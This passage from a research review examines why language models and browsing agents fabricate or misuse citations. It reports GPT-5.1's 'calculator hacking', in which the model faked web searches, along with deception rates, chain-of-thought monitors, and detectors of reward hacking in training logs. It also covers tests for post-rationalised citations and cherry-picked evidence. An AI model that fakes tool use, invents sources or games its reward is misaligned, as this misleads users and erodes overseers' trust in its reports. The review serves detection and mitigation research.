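In a fourth experiment, Naboulsi looked for signs of fabrication in the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B. Naboulsi trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applied it to citations. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored 0.947 on ordinary statements but only 0.434 on citations. A second probe, trained on citations from other questions, scored 0.886.

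The activations therefore differ between invented and real citations, and question difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference, since a probe for difficulty scored only 0.522. This doesn't show that the model represents a citation as false, let alone that training on a reward caused it to give a false one. Naboulsi had planned to run the main test on a 70-billion-parameter model but couldn't afford to.

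### A judge that changed during the study

The judge's verdicts shifted while it was working through the citations. Naboulsi found this by reading its 31,980 judgements in order.

| Part of the run | Judged without any lookup | Judged fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 citations | 1.6% | 36.9% |
| Next 7,500 | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Last 7,980 | 1.1% | 49.8% |

The mix of models, prompts and questions barely changed between these periods, so the cause must be the judge or its web tools. The judge went back to looking things up, but its verdicts did not return to their earlier level, and Naboulsi couldn't explain why.

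Such a shift would bias the comparisons if it affected some models or prompts more than others. A test found no sign that it varied with the stage of training. A test based on the three periods found no significant difference between prompts, but a test based on how much the judge had searched did find one, which came from the prompt that encouraged models to admit uncertainty. When Naboulsi had the judge repeat 500 earlier judgements, about one in six changed, with no detectable difference between prompts. But this check included only about 62 citations per prompt in each period, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

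The study is still a preprint by one author, Naboulsi, who was also the only person to label citations by hand to validate the judge. In one blind check, 12 of the judge's 60 "fabricated" verdicts were wrong, so the exact fabrication rates are unreliable. The contrast between base and post-trained models is more reliable, because it appears in every model family and domain and holds in both versions of the analysis. The study covers only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

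### Reward hacking or following instructions

Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is instruction-following. A model asked for two citations may invent them to comply, even if no evaluator ever rewarded it for inventing citations. The length control doesn't rule this out, because a request for citations is also an instruction.

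The prompt that encouraged models to admit uncertainty cut fabrication for obscure works from 29% to 8%, which also fits this explanation. Reward hacking could produce the same result if the models had learned to give sources only when an evaluator seemed to want them.

Changing the reward during training could help show whether models invent citations because they were rewarded for citing or because they are following instructions to cite. Researchers could train three copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for the number of citations, another for citations that exist, and the third without regard to citations. If only the first copy fabricated more citations, even when nobody asked for sources, following instructions would be a poor explanation.

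Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, ran part of this experiment. Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model, with a reward based on whether its references appear in scholarly databases:

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of references, $N_{\text{valid}}$ and $N_{\text{invalid}}$ are the numbers that pass and fail the check, $|S|$ is the number of sentences in the answer, and $k$ is the number of those sentences with no citation. An answer with no references scores −1. On 40 medical questions, the share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best checkpoint, while the average number of references rose from 7.2 to 7.7. Changing the reward can therefore reduce fabrication without making a model cite less.

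The reduction was modest, and later checkpoints were slightly worse. Goyal picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions, which probably makes the reduction look a little larger than it was. The model's average reward at that checkpoint was −1.31, so it could have scored higher simply by citing nothing. Its habit of giving references seems to have been hard to remove, at least with this amount of training. Goyal didn't train any model with a reward for the number of citations, so the project can't show that such a reward causes fabrication.

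### Other comparisons

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of post-training. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten commercially deployed models and classified between 11.4% and 56.8% of each model's references as fabricated. All ten had been post-trained, so post-training doesn't lead to one typical rate. Newer models didn't always have lower rates. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o mini to 11.4% for GPT-5 mini, which also gave fewer than half as many references, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

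Naser also collected 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request references, and none contained a formal citation. In Naboulsi's study, by contrast, 68% of answers cited something when the prompt was only the question, probably because the questions asked for particular works. Naser concludes that the request for citations causes the fabrication. But the audit didn't include base models, so it can't show whether post-training made the models more responsive to that request.

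*Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that preference optimisation increased both the number of supported claims and the number of refusals in OLMo 3 7B, and that reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims that were supported. This comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning and measures factual claims rather than citations, so it doesn't contradict Naboulsi's results, but it suggests that these two stages don't always make models less accurate.

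### What carries over to browsing agents

A browsing agent can cite pages it has found, so it has less need to invent references. Naboulsi warns against assuming that search solves the problem, since commercial legal research tools still make things up even though they can search a case-law database. If post-training teaches a model to supply citations whenever asked, an agent whose search fails might attach a real page that doesn't support its claim.

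Naboulsi's results can't show whether this happens. Naboulsi planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support as a separate category, and considered it a cleaner sign of reward hacking because it doesn't depend on recalling a reference. But the instructions given to the judge left this category out and told the judge not to grade whether the surrounding claim was supported, so the study recorded no such cases.

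*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* comes closer to browsing. It tested whether models would move a citation to another passage when the claim's words were planted there. On Natural Questions, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved its citation for 14.0% of claims, and the three search agents trained from it did so for 12.8% to 14.7%. Across four datasets, none of the agents was consistently better than the original model, and one was slightly worse overall. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points but could have missed a smaller one. All four models had already been through instruction training, so the study can't show whether that stage caused the behavior.

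## What has been observed in deployed search systems

In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The company's December 2025 post *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour at deployment.

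As a hypothetical example, suppose a user asks how much a city's population grew in ten years. The model enters 8.8 − 8.2 into the browser tool, gets 0.6, and writes as if it had looked up both figures, though it took them from memory. The answer may be right. A reward that checks only whether the model used the tool would score the subtraction as highly as a real search. The tool-call hacking that Ma and colleagues describe exploits a similar weakness.

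OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, lists a behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that using the calculator let the model avoid giving sources, but the card doesn't explain how.

This is better evidence about causes than an ordinary audit can give, because OpenAI could check that the behaviour matched a known error in the reward, while an auditor who finds a misleading answer has to guess what produced it. The timing is also consistent with this cause. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 7.7% of GPT-5.1's responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic were deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the figure was 1.6%, slightly below GPT-5's. The card has no separate figure for calculator hacking, but if calculator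 hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deception, its near-disappearance would explain much of the fall.

The case suggests that a widely used model learned to appear to search because its training rewarded that appearance, but it isn't a controlled experiment, which would need two training runs that differ only in the bug. Successive models differ in many other ways, and outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what the reward was. The bug also concerned tool use, so the case doesn't show that evaluators' preference for citations leads to padding or cherry-picking.

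### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can test for failures they expect, but few would think to test whether a model uses its browser for arithmetic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require developers to anticipate the failure. They pick a random user message from a recent conversation with an older model, keep the conversation up to that point, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and language models count the familiar kinds. After the release, the researchers repeat the counts on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

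The sample contains about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, use through OpenAI's API and conversations with attached files, so it probably misses a lot of professional research.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests. A model that searches properly only when it detects signs of a test would look more honest in conventional tests than it is in use.

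The audit identified calculator hacking when applied to GPT-5.1 after the fact, so it would have revealed the problem before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. But the researchers already knew about it, and a common behaviour is easier to find than a rare one. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of what the audit can detect.

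### How good the forecasts were

The researchers track 20 kinds of misbehaviour, several of which concern honesty about research. The closest to falsely claiming to have searched is "lying about tools", which covers misstating what a tool returned or inventing results and attributing them to a tool. "Fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. Rates in the table are per 100,000 responses.

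| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast $f$ against an observed rate $r$ as

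$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{f}{r}, \frac{r}{f}\right)$$

so that a forecast of half the true rate and a forecast of double both count as an error of 2. The median error across the models was 1.5. For lying about tools it was only 1.04, and the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple. For calculator hacking it was about 21, the worst of the 20, and the forecast implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate when the real rate also tripled.

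The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They had generated the replies through a different pipeline from the one ChatGPT uses, and have since changed this. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the live environment. It makes sense that misuse of a tool would be sensitive to how the simulation handles that tool. Browsing is also hard to simulate because the web changes between the original conversation and the replay.

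For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more useful for large changes, with a smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI improved the pipeline after releasing GPT-5.4, so these forecasts do not strictly predate the release, though the researchers finalized them before looking at the results.

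OpenAI had included a first version of these forecasts in the GPT-5.4 card and concluded there that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. It is debatable whether a tripling of lies about tools counts as very significant. The new rate is about one in 480 responses, which is rare for any one user but adds up to a lot of false claims across ChatGPT's many users. Many of the responses counted needed no tools, so the rate among answers that involved a search could be considerably higher.

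The threefold rise in calculator hacking is harder to interpret. The original bug may still affect later models, or something else may now encourage the behavior. Mistakes by the model that counts the cases can also distort rates this low. One false alarm per 10,000 responses would account for nearly all of GPT-5.2's 11 cases per 100,000, although a constant rate of false alarms wouldn't explain the increase.

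None of the 20 categories covers a real citation that doesn't support its claim, or an answer that leaves out contrary evidence. Most of the honesty categories depend on a contradiction between what the model tells the user and what it did or thought. Citing a weak source with no sign of doubt in the model's reasoning wouldn't fall under any of them.

### What happens when the browser fails

OpenAI has also tested whether models are honest about searching when the browser doesn't work. The model gets a question that requires browsing, but the tool returns only errors, and a grader checks whether the response is deceptive. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a deception rate of 61% for o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model, and 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version. The card for GPT-5.2 reports 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2.

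The large drop came after OpenAI changed what it rewarded. Earlier models had made up information when a tool was unreliable, so the company trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This fits the idea that training incentives affect how often models invent searches, but GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways that could have contributed to the drop. Because the test closely resembles the training, the improvement may not extend to subtler failures, such as a search that works but returns nothing relevant.

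The broken-browser test also shows that one honesty test can be a poor guide to other kinds of dishonesty. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, deception in ordinary traffic fell by almost four-fifths, while the broken-browser result barely changed. Every browser call fails in this test, so it would not catch calculator hacking, in which the model misuses a working browser.

A related test removed the images from questions about scientific charts. When the prompt imposed a strict format, such as giving only an integer, the deception rate was 34.3% for GPT-5.1 and 88.8% for GPT-5.2. With looser formats, the rates were 34.1% and 54%. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the format instruction over admitting that it had no image. The test didn't involve browsing, but a user who demands citations after a failed search creates much the same conflict. Instruction-following is therefore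 an alternative explanation to reward hacking here, as it was for Naboulsi's models.

### Deception in ordinary use

OpenAI estimates deception in ordinary use by having a language model check the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In a representative set of conversations, this monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. On an internal test set, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it flagged 84% of all the deceptive responses.

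The 81% may not hold in ordinary traffic, where deception could be much rarer than in the test set. If only 1% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive, the monitor would correctly flag 0.84% of all responses, and the other 1.26 points of the 2.1% it flagged would be false alarms, so only 40% of its flags would be right. The comparison between models is more reliable than either figure alone, provided the monitor works equally well on both models' reasoning.

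GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 in every category except one, choosing not to cite sources when its instructions required them. In many of these cases it had no relevant source to cite. OpenAI counts this as deception, but a reader may be better off with no citation than with an irrelevant one. A developer who trained the model out of this by rewarding citations could end up encouraging irrelevant ones.

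According to the card, models may learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning, or they may instead pick up some deception from their pretraining data.

The GPT-5.2 system card reports a single figure of 1.6% for fabricated citations, false statements about which tools the model ran, and other behaviours such as overconfidence, so this figure can't show how often the model invents a source.

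The cards report factual accuracy separately. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law and academic essays, as graded by a language model with web access. When OpenAI validated its grader for GPT-5, people agreed with it on 75% of claims, and the company's own inspection suggested that the grader was usually right when it reported an error that people had missed. These results are evidence against the claim that current search products are generally inaccurate. However, the GPT-5.2 card doesn't report whether each cited page supports its claim.

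### An early audit of citations

Outsiders can check a search product's citations without access to the model's reasoning. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues asked each of four search products 1,450 questions, and 34 annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. The products are long out of date, but the audit's method is still useful, as is its finding that people seemed to prefer badly sourced answers.

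| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations helped support the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Products whose answers seemed more useful tended to have lower citation precision (correlation −0.96) and lower recall (−0.53).

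The correlation of −0.96 is much weaker evidence that people reward bad sourcing than it looks. It can be reproduced from the four pairs of averages in the table, so it describes four products and can't show that people preferred the worse-sourced answers from any one of them. The four products' usefulness scores also fell within a narrow range, from 4.34 to 4.62.

The annotators also rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so citation padding or impressive source names couldn't have influenced them. Search Arena voters, by contrast, saw the citations and could open them.

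Liu and colleagues think the pattern arose because some products copied or closely paraphrased their sources. Copying raises precision, but the copied sentence may not answer the question. Bing Chat copied the most and had the highest precision. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it gave well-supported statements about biological evolution, while YouChat gave a relevant answer with no citations. The researchers don't believe useful answers and good citations are fundamentally at odds.

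If the copying explanation is right, choosing answers by perceived usefulness could have lowered citation precision by favouring products that wrote more freely, even if nobody preferred bad citations. Rewarding precision alone could have encouraged products to copy irrelevant text.

### Why audits rarely identify the cause

Suppose an agent claims that a drug helps people but cites a study of mice. Its search may have found no studies of people, it may have overlooked the word "mice", or it may have learned in training that a claim with any citation scores better than one without. The answer would be identical in all three cases.

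Some of the errors in the 2023 audit seem to come from failed searches. Citation recall averaged 44.3% on essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, which rarely have a ready answer online, and 63.4% on Google queries with a short answer in Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues suggest that the product writes unsupported statements when search finds nothing directly relevant. But an evaluator who never checks support would allow the same statements, so the pattern doesn't rule out a role for training.

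Search logs would show whether the agent ever retrieved a study of people. If it did and cited the mouse study anyway, distinguishing a misreading from a habit learned in training would require at least some knowledge of the reward. OpenAI had that knowledge in the case of calculator hacking, but an outside auditor usually lacks it.

Williams and colleagues found that rates for a typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain part of this. An audit may therefore not describe the same product a few months later, and a change in scores between two audits needn't come from new training.

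Outsiders can copy part of OpenAI's method by replaying public conversations. The researchers tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT exchanges from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For the misalignment categories, the error was 2.5 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. An outside group could therefore roughly estimate how often a model makes false claims about its tools, but would still need the developer's help to find out why.

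Citation audits can also miss cherry-picking. The annotators in the 2023 study read only the pages that an answer cited, so a one-sided answer that described its sources accurately would score 100% on both citation recall and citation precision.

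## How the gap between looking sourced and being accurate is detected

Most audits check each claim against the page it cites, which reveals padded and unsupported citations but not missing evidence. Researchers have also tested whether a model used the sources it cites, whether its training score has diverged from an independent score, and whether the evidence it read was a fair sample.

### Checking each claim against its source

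*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of check to audit nine search and deep research products. A language model first splits an answer into statements. A program downloads the text of every listed source and records which statements cite it. A judge then decides whether each source supports each statement, including sources that the statement doesn't cite.

Suppose an agent retrieves ten pages and writes four statements, and exactly one page supports each statement. If the agent cites all ten pages after every statement, citation recall is 4/4, because each statement has its supporting page. But only four of the 40 citations help, so precision is 4/40. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

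$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites all ten pages after every statement | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Cites the right page after each statement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites the right page each time, but leaves out contrary evidence on the other six | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The check detects padding as long as it measures precision, because the padded answer would get full marks on recall alone. Like the 2023 audit, it can't detect cherry-picking.

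The results also depend on the choice of labels. Miroyan and colleagues used three, and reserved "irrelevant" for claims completely unrelated to the page. A study of mice cited for a claim about people therefore fits none of the three well. This may be why some citations to related pages that don't support the claim were labeled irrelevant.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured the judge's errors by having two annotators repeat 100 of its decisions about whether a source supported a statement. The correlation between the judge and the annotators was 0.62. If the judge and the annotators each marked half of the source-statement pairs as supported, they disagreed on about 19% of them. If the judge made random errors at that rate, the padded answer's measured precision would rise from 10% to about 25%, and the well-cited answer's would fall from 100% to 81%. Heavy padding would still be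 obvious, but a small difference between two products could easily be noise.

About 15% of the web addresses in the audit returned an error, often because of a paywall or a missing page, and the researchers left these sources out of the calculations that needed their text. Miroyan and colleagues also excluded pages they couldn't download. Suppose an answer has 100 citations, of which 15 are unreachable and 68 of the other 85 are accurate. The reported accuracy is 80%, but the true figure could be from 68% to 83%. An agent trained against such a check might also learn to cite pages behind paywalls, since excluded pages can't lower its score. Counting unreachable pages as failures would discourage it from citing the many academic journals that have paywalls.

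Pages can also change between the agent's visit and the audit. Saving the text when the agent reads it, as WebGPT did with its quotes, avoids this problem.

### Testing whether the model used the source

A page can support a claim even if the model never relied on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page affected what the model wrote. If the model answers from memory and then cites a page that supports the answer, the citation fails the last condition. The paper calls this post-rationalisation.

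The most direct test is to remove the cited page and see whether the model still makes the claim. If $A$ is the set of retrieved pages, $a$ the cited page and $s$ the statement, the effect of removing the page is

$$\Delta = \log P(s \mid A) - \log P(s \mid A \setminus \{a\})$$

If the probability of the statement falls from 0.9 to 0.3, $\Delta$ is about 1.1, so the page mattered. If it falls only to 0.85, $\Delta$ is about 0.06. A drop this small is hard to interpret because another page may contain the same fact, or the model may have learned the fact in training and also taken it from the page.

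The planting test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* avoids some of this ambiguity because the original source stays available. The researchers copied four words of a claim into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, then had the model answer again. In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead.

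The original Qwen model moved 14.8% of its citations in this way on HAGRID, a question set based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on RAGTruth, whose passages come from the wider web. The Wikipedia figures may therefore overstate the problem for browsing agents. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* reported a rate of up to 57%, but for a different and much larger model. It also counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. The later study found that 60–74% of answers repeated the words even when nobody had planted them, so that filter shows little about the effect of planting.

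The later study also measured false alarms by repeating the test without the planted words. When the researchers swapped in a passage from an unrelated question and planted nothing, models cited it in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%. In another version of the test, the researchers used a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The original model cited that passage somewhere in all of its new answers without the planted words and in 79–90% of them with the words, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations.

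Planting can also miss post-rationalisation, because a model that answers from memory and then attaches the right article will pass if the four planted words don't lead it to cite a different one. Neither planting nor removal tests for cherry-picking, because an agent may rely heavily on the one favourable trial it cites.

### Comparing scores during training

Developers who can observe training can score the same answers with both the training judge and a better evaluator, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel of three judges. Unlike OpenAI's replays of old conversations, this comparison can show roughly when reward hacking began.

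Running a panel of strong judges throughout training is expensive, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested whether detectors could find reward hacking from the training logs alone. This required runs in which the researchers knew when hacking had started, so they built a flaw into the reward:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

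Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is a judge's ordinary rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a given irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a fixed format, a friendly tone and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following or health questions, with one feature per run. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In one, it increasingly ended its health answers by telling users to feel free to ask more.

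The researchers dated the start of hacking from the average gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers that used the trick. They found the first training step at which both measures passed their thresholds, repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds, and used the most common result. By the formula above, the gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn it. The date therefore marks when the trick spread, and the answers may have gotten worse at a different time.

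Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature often appeared in good answers early in training, perhaps because the model learned the feature along with useful behaviour. If the same holds for citations, which often accompany good answers, models could start padding answers with them early in training. But this is a guess based on six runs that did not involve browsing.

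The detectors had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and training steps, but not the clean score or the bonus. The researchers' detector is a language model agent that compares early and late answers to look for a suspicious pattern, then narrows down when that pattern became common. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on several models, and with simpler monitors that read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed points. All but one version of these monitors also had the training score.

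| Detector | Average dating error, in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 0 of 6 |
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 45 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 46 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 70 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor, without scores | 72 | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor, with scores | 100 | 3 of 6 |

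The averages cover only the runs that each detector flagged. The best detector was within 16 steps in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the other, but the trick spread so gradually in that run that different thresholds gave dates up to 142 steps apart. The detector's estimates typically varied by about 8 steps across repeated tests, compared with about 160 for the monitor without scores. It cost about 5 cents per run, while Claude Code with Opus cost $1.56.

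Some early detections were probably mistakes. Claude Code with Haiku dated one case of self-praise to step 158, about 300 steps too early, because answers were getting longer. The best detector labelled the "feel free" trick as length inflation, although its evidence included the phrase. A developer who acted on that label might penalise long answers without addressing the real trick.

These results don't show how quickly a detector could stop a bad run, because the detectors worked on complete logs. They could compare early answers with much later ones, which a developer wouldn't have yet during a run. The detectors missed none of the six test runs, but a program that always reported hacking would also have missed none. Because all six runs contained hacking, the results don't give a false-alarm rate.

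The tricks also left recurring words or formats in the answers. Cherry-picking may not leave such a pattern, and the detectors had no search logs showing what a browsing agent had passed over.

A second evaluator helps only if it doesn't share the first one's biases. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded some of the same tricks. In their own experiment, the clean and biased scores came from the same model, so any other bias of that model would affect both.

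### Looking for the evidence that was left out

Some evaluations score balance from the report alone. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, has criteria for presenting opposing views and for not relying too heavily on a few documents. A judge can notice that a report has no opposing views, but needs outside knowledge to tell whether important ones exist.

DeepTRACE includes a simple test of this kind. It asks 168 debate questions and counts an answer as one-sided unless it has at least one statement on each side. Of the five deep research products in the audit, GPT-5's had the highest citation accuracy, at 79.1%, but 54.7% of its debate answers were one-sided. For Microsoft's Copilot, the figure was 94.8%. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also give an example in which GPT-5's answers followed whichever side the question took. Asking a question from both sides is therefore an easy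 way to find answers that simply accept its premise.

The measure is crude. An answer can pass by including one token objection, and a nearly one-sided answer may be right if the evidence is nearly one-sided. The questions also invited one-sided answers, such as one that asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, compared what agents read with a fixed pool of documents. Each document $i$ has a score $Y_i$ from −1 to 1 for how strongly it supports one side or the other, and the average over all $N$ documents is the pool's overall direction:

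$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

In the earlier example of ten supplement trials, if the one that found an effect is scored 1 and the nine that found none are scored 0, the pool average is 0.1. An agent that opens only the positive trial and one other has read evidence that averages 0.5, even if it cites both accurately.

Researchers tested a public research agent on 36 tasks, listing the supporting documents first in some runs and the opposing documents first in others. After the agent had opened two documents, the average of what it had read differed from the pool average by 0.57. Reversing the order changed the average of what it had read by 0.58. Any sample of two documents can be unrepresentative, but the effect of the order shows that a search engine's ranking can make an agent's reading one-sided with no change in training.

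Xiao and colleagues then tried to estimate the pool average from what the agent had read. Their method predicts a score for every document, and corrects the average prediction $\bar{m}$ using the documents that the agent opened:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} \frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here $K$ is the maximum number of search rounds, $Y_t$ and $m_t$ are the actual and predicted scores of the document opened in round $t$, $p_t$ is the probability that the agent would choose that document, and $s_t$ is the probability that the search would last that long. Documents that the agent was unlikely to open get more weight because they represent similar ones that it missed. The final estimate keeps only part of this correction, since a few unlikely choices could otherwise distort the estimate.

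The full method reduced the error from 0.57 to 0.23, but the predictions alone reduced it to 0.24, so the correction added little. On 200 questions from medical reviews, the full method reduced the error only from 0.174 to 0.158, while the predictions alone had an error of 0.257.

The method also can't show whether one way of searching is more biased than another, because it corrects both towards the same pool average. To find out whether training made an agent's searches more one-sided, researchers would need to compare the documents it opened before and after training, using the same pool.

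Even then, they could miss cherry-picking in the written answer. An agent that opened all ten trials but cited only the positive one would still have read a representative sample. Comparing the documents it opened with those it cited would expose this.

On the open web, nobody has a complete pool of relevant documents or knows the probability that an agent would open each one. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), a small study of two agents, gives this as a reason its search records can't show how representative the agents' sources were. An auditor can instead search independently for evidence against an agent's answer, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

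Checking claims more thoroughly is only a partial substitute. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an agent that verifies the claims in research reports in several steps. On the paper's own benchmark, the agent was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system. A checker like this can reject a false claim even when the cited page supports it. But it would pass a true claim such as "one trial found that the supplement works", even if many other trials had found no effect.

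### Disagreement between checkers

Part of the remaining error may come from the people who label the claims. *DeepFact* attributes most of its verifier's remaining disagreements with other datasets to differences in how annotators judged the claims. It therefore publishes a reason for each label in its own benchmark, so that others can challenge and correct it.

Judges can disagree just as much when they have the same instructions. *RubricAtlas* (2026) checked research agents' reports against ten rules about facts, evidence and reasoning. One judge setting with low effort flagged 11,956 violations, while another with high effort flagged 6,719. A developer who changed the judge between two audits could therefore mistake a difference in the judges' strictness for a change in the agent. Keeping the same judge doesn't always prevent this, since the judge in Naboulsi's study changed its behaviour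 partway through the data collection. It is safer to mix both agents' answers and score them in the same run.

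## Which remedies have been tested, and how well they work

A developer who can detect unsupported citations can also add the check to the reward, so the agent loses points for them during training. These checks improve citations, but they can only reward the kinds of evidence they are designed to detect. Other remedies keep what the score measures the same but are meant to make it harder to exploit.

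### Separate rewards for correctness and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained Llama 2 7B to write cited answers. The model had already learned to imitate cited answers written by ChatGPT. It received a question and five retrieved passages, and did not do its own searching.

The reward had three parts. The model gained 0.2 points for each key fact from the reference answer that it included and lost 0.2 for each one it left out. It gained or lost the same amount for each sentence, depending on whether the cited passages supported it, and for each citation, depending on whether it helped support its sentence. A separate model checked the citations by judging whether one text followed from another.

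These weights heavily penalize padding. In the earlier example of four statements and ten pages, citing only the right page each time earns 1.6 points: 0.8 for support and 0.8 for useful citations. Citing all ten pages every time still earns 0.8 for support, but the 36 useless citations outweigh the four useful ones and bring the total to −5.6.

Huang and colleagues compared this with a single score that added up the same three parts. In both cases, they first trained the model on its own best-scoring answers, then applied reinforcement learning. ELI5 is the set of Reddit questions that WebGPT also used, and ASQA contains ambiguous questions with several correct answers.

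| Measure | After imitation | One overall score | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5, key facts included | 12.0% | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| ELI5, citation recall | 49.7% | 55.6% | 60.9% |
| ELI5, citation precision | 45.7% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| ASQA, key facts included | 35.6% | 37.3% | 40.1% |
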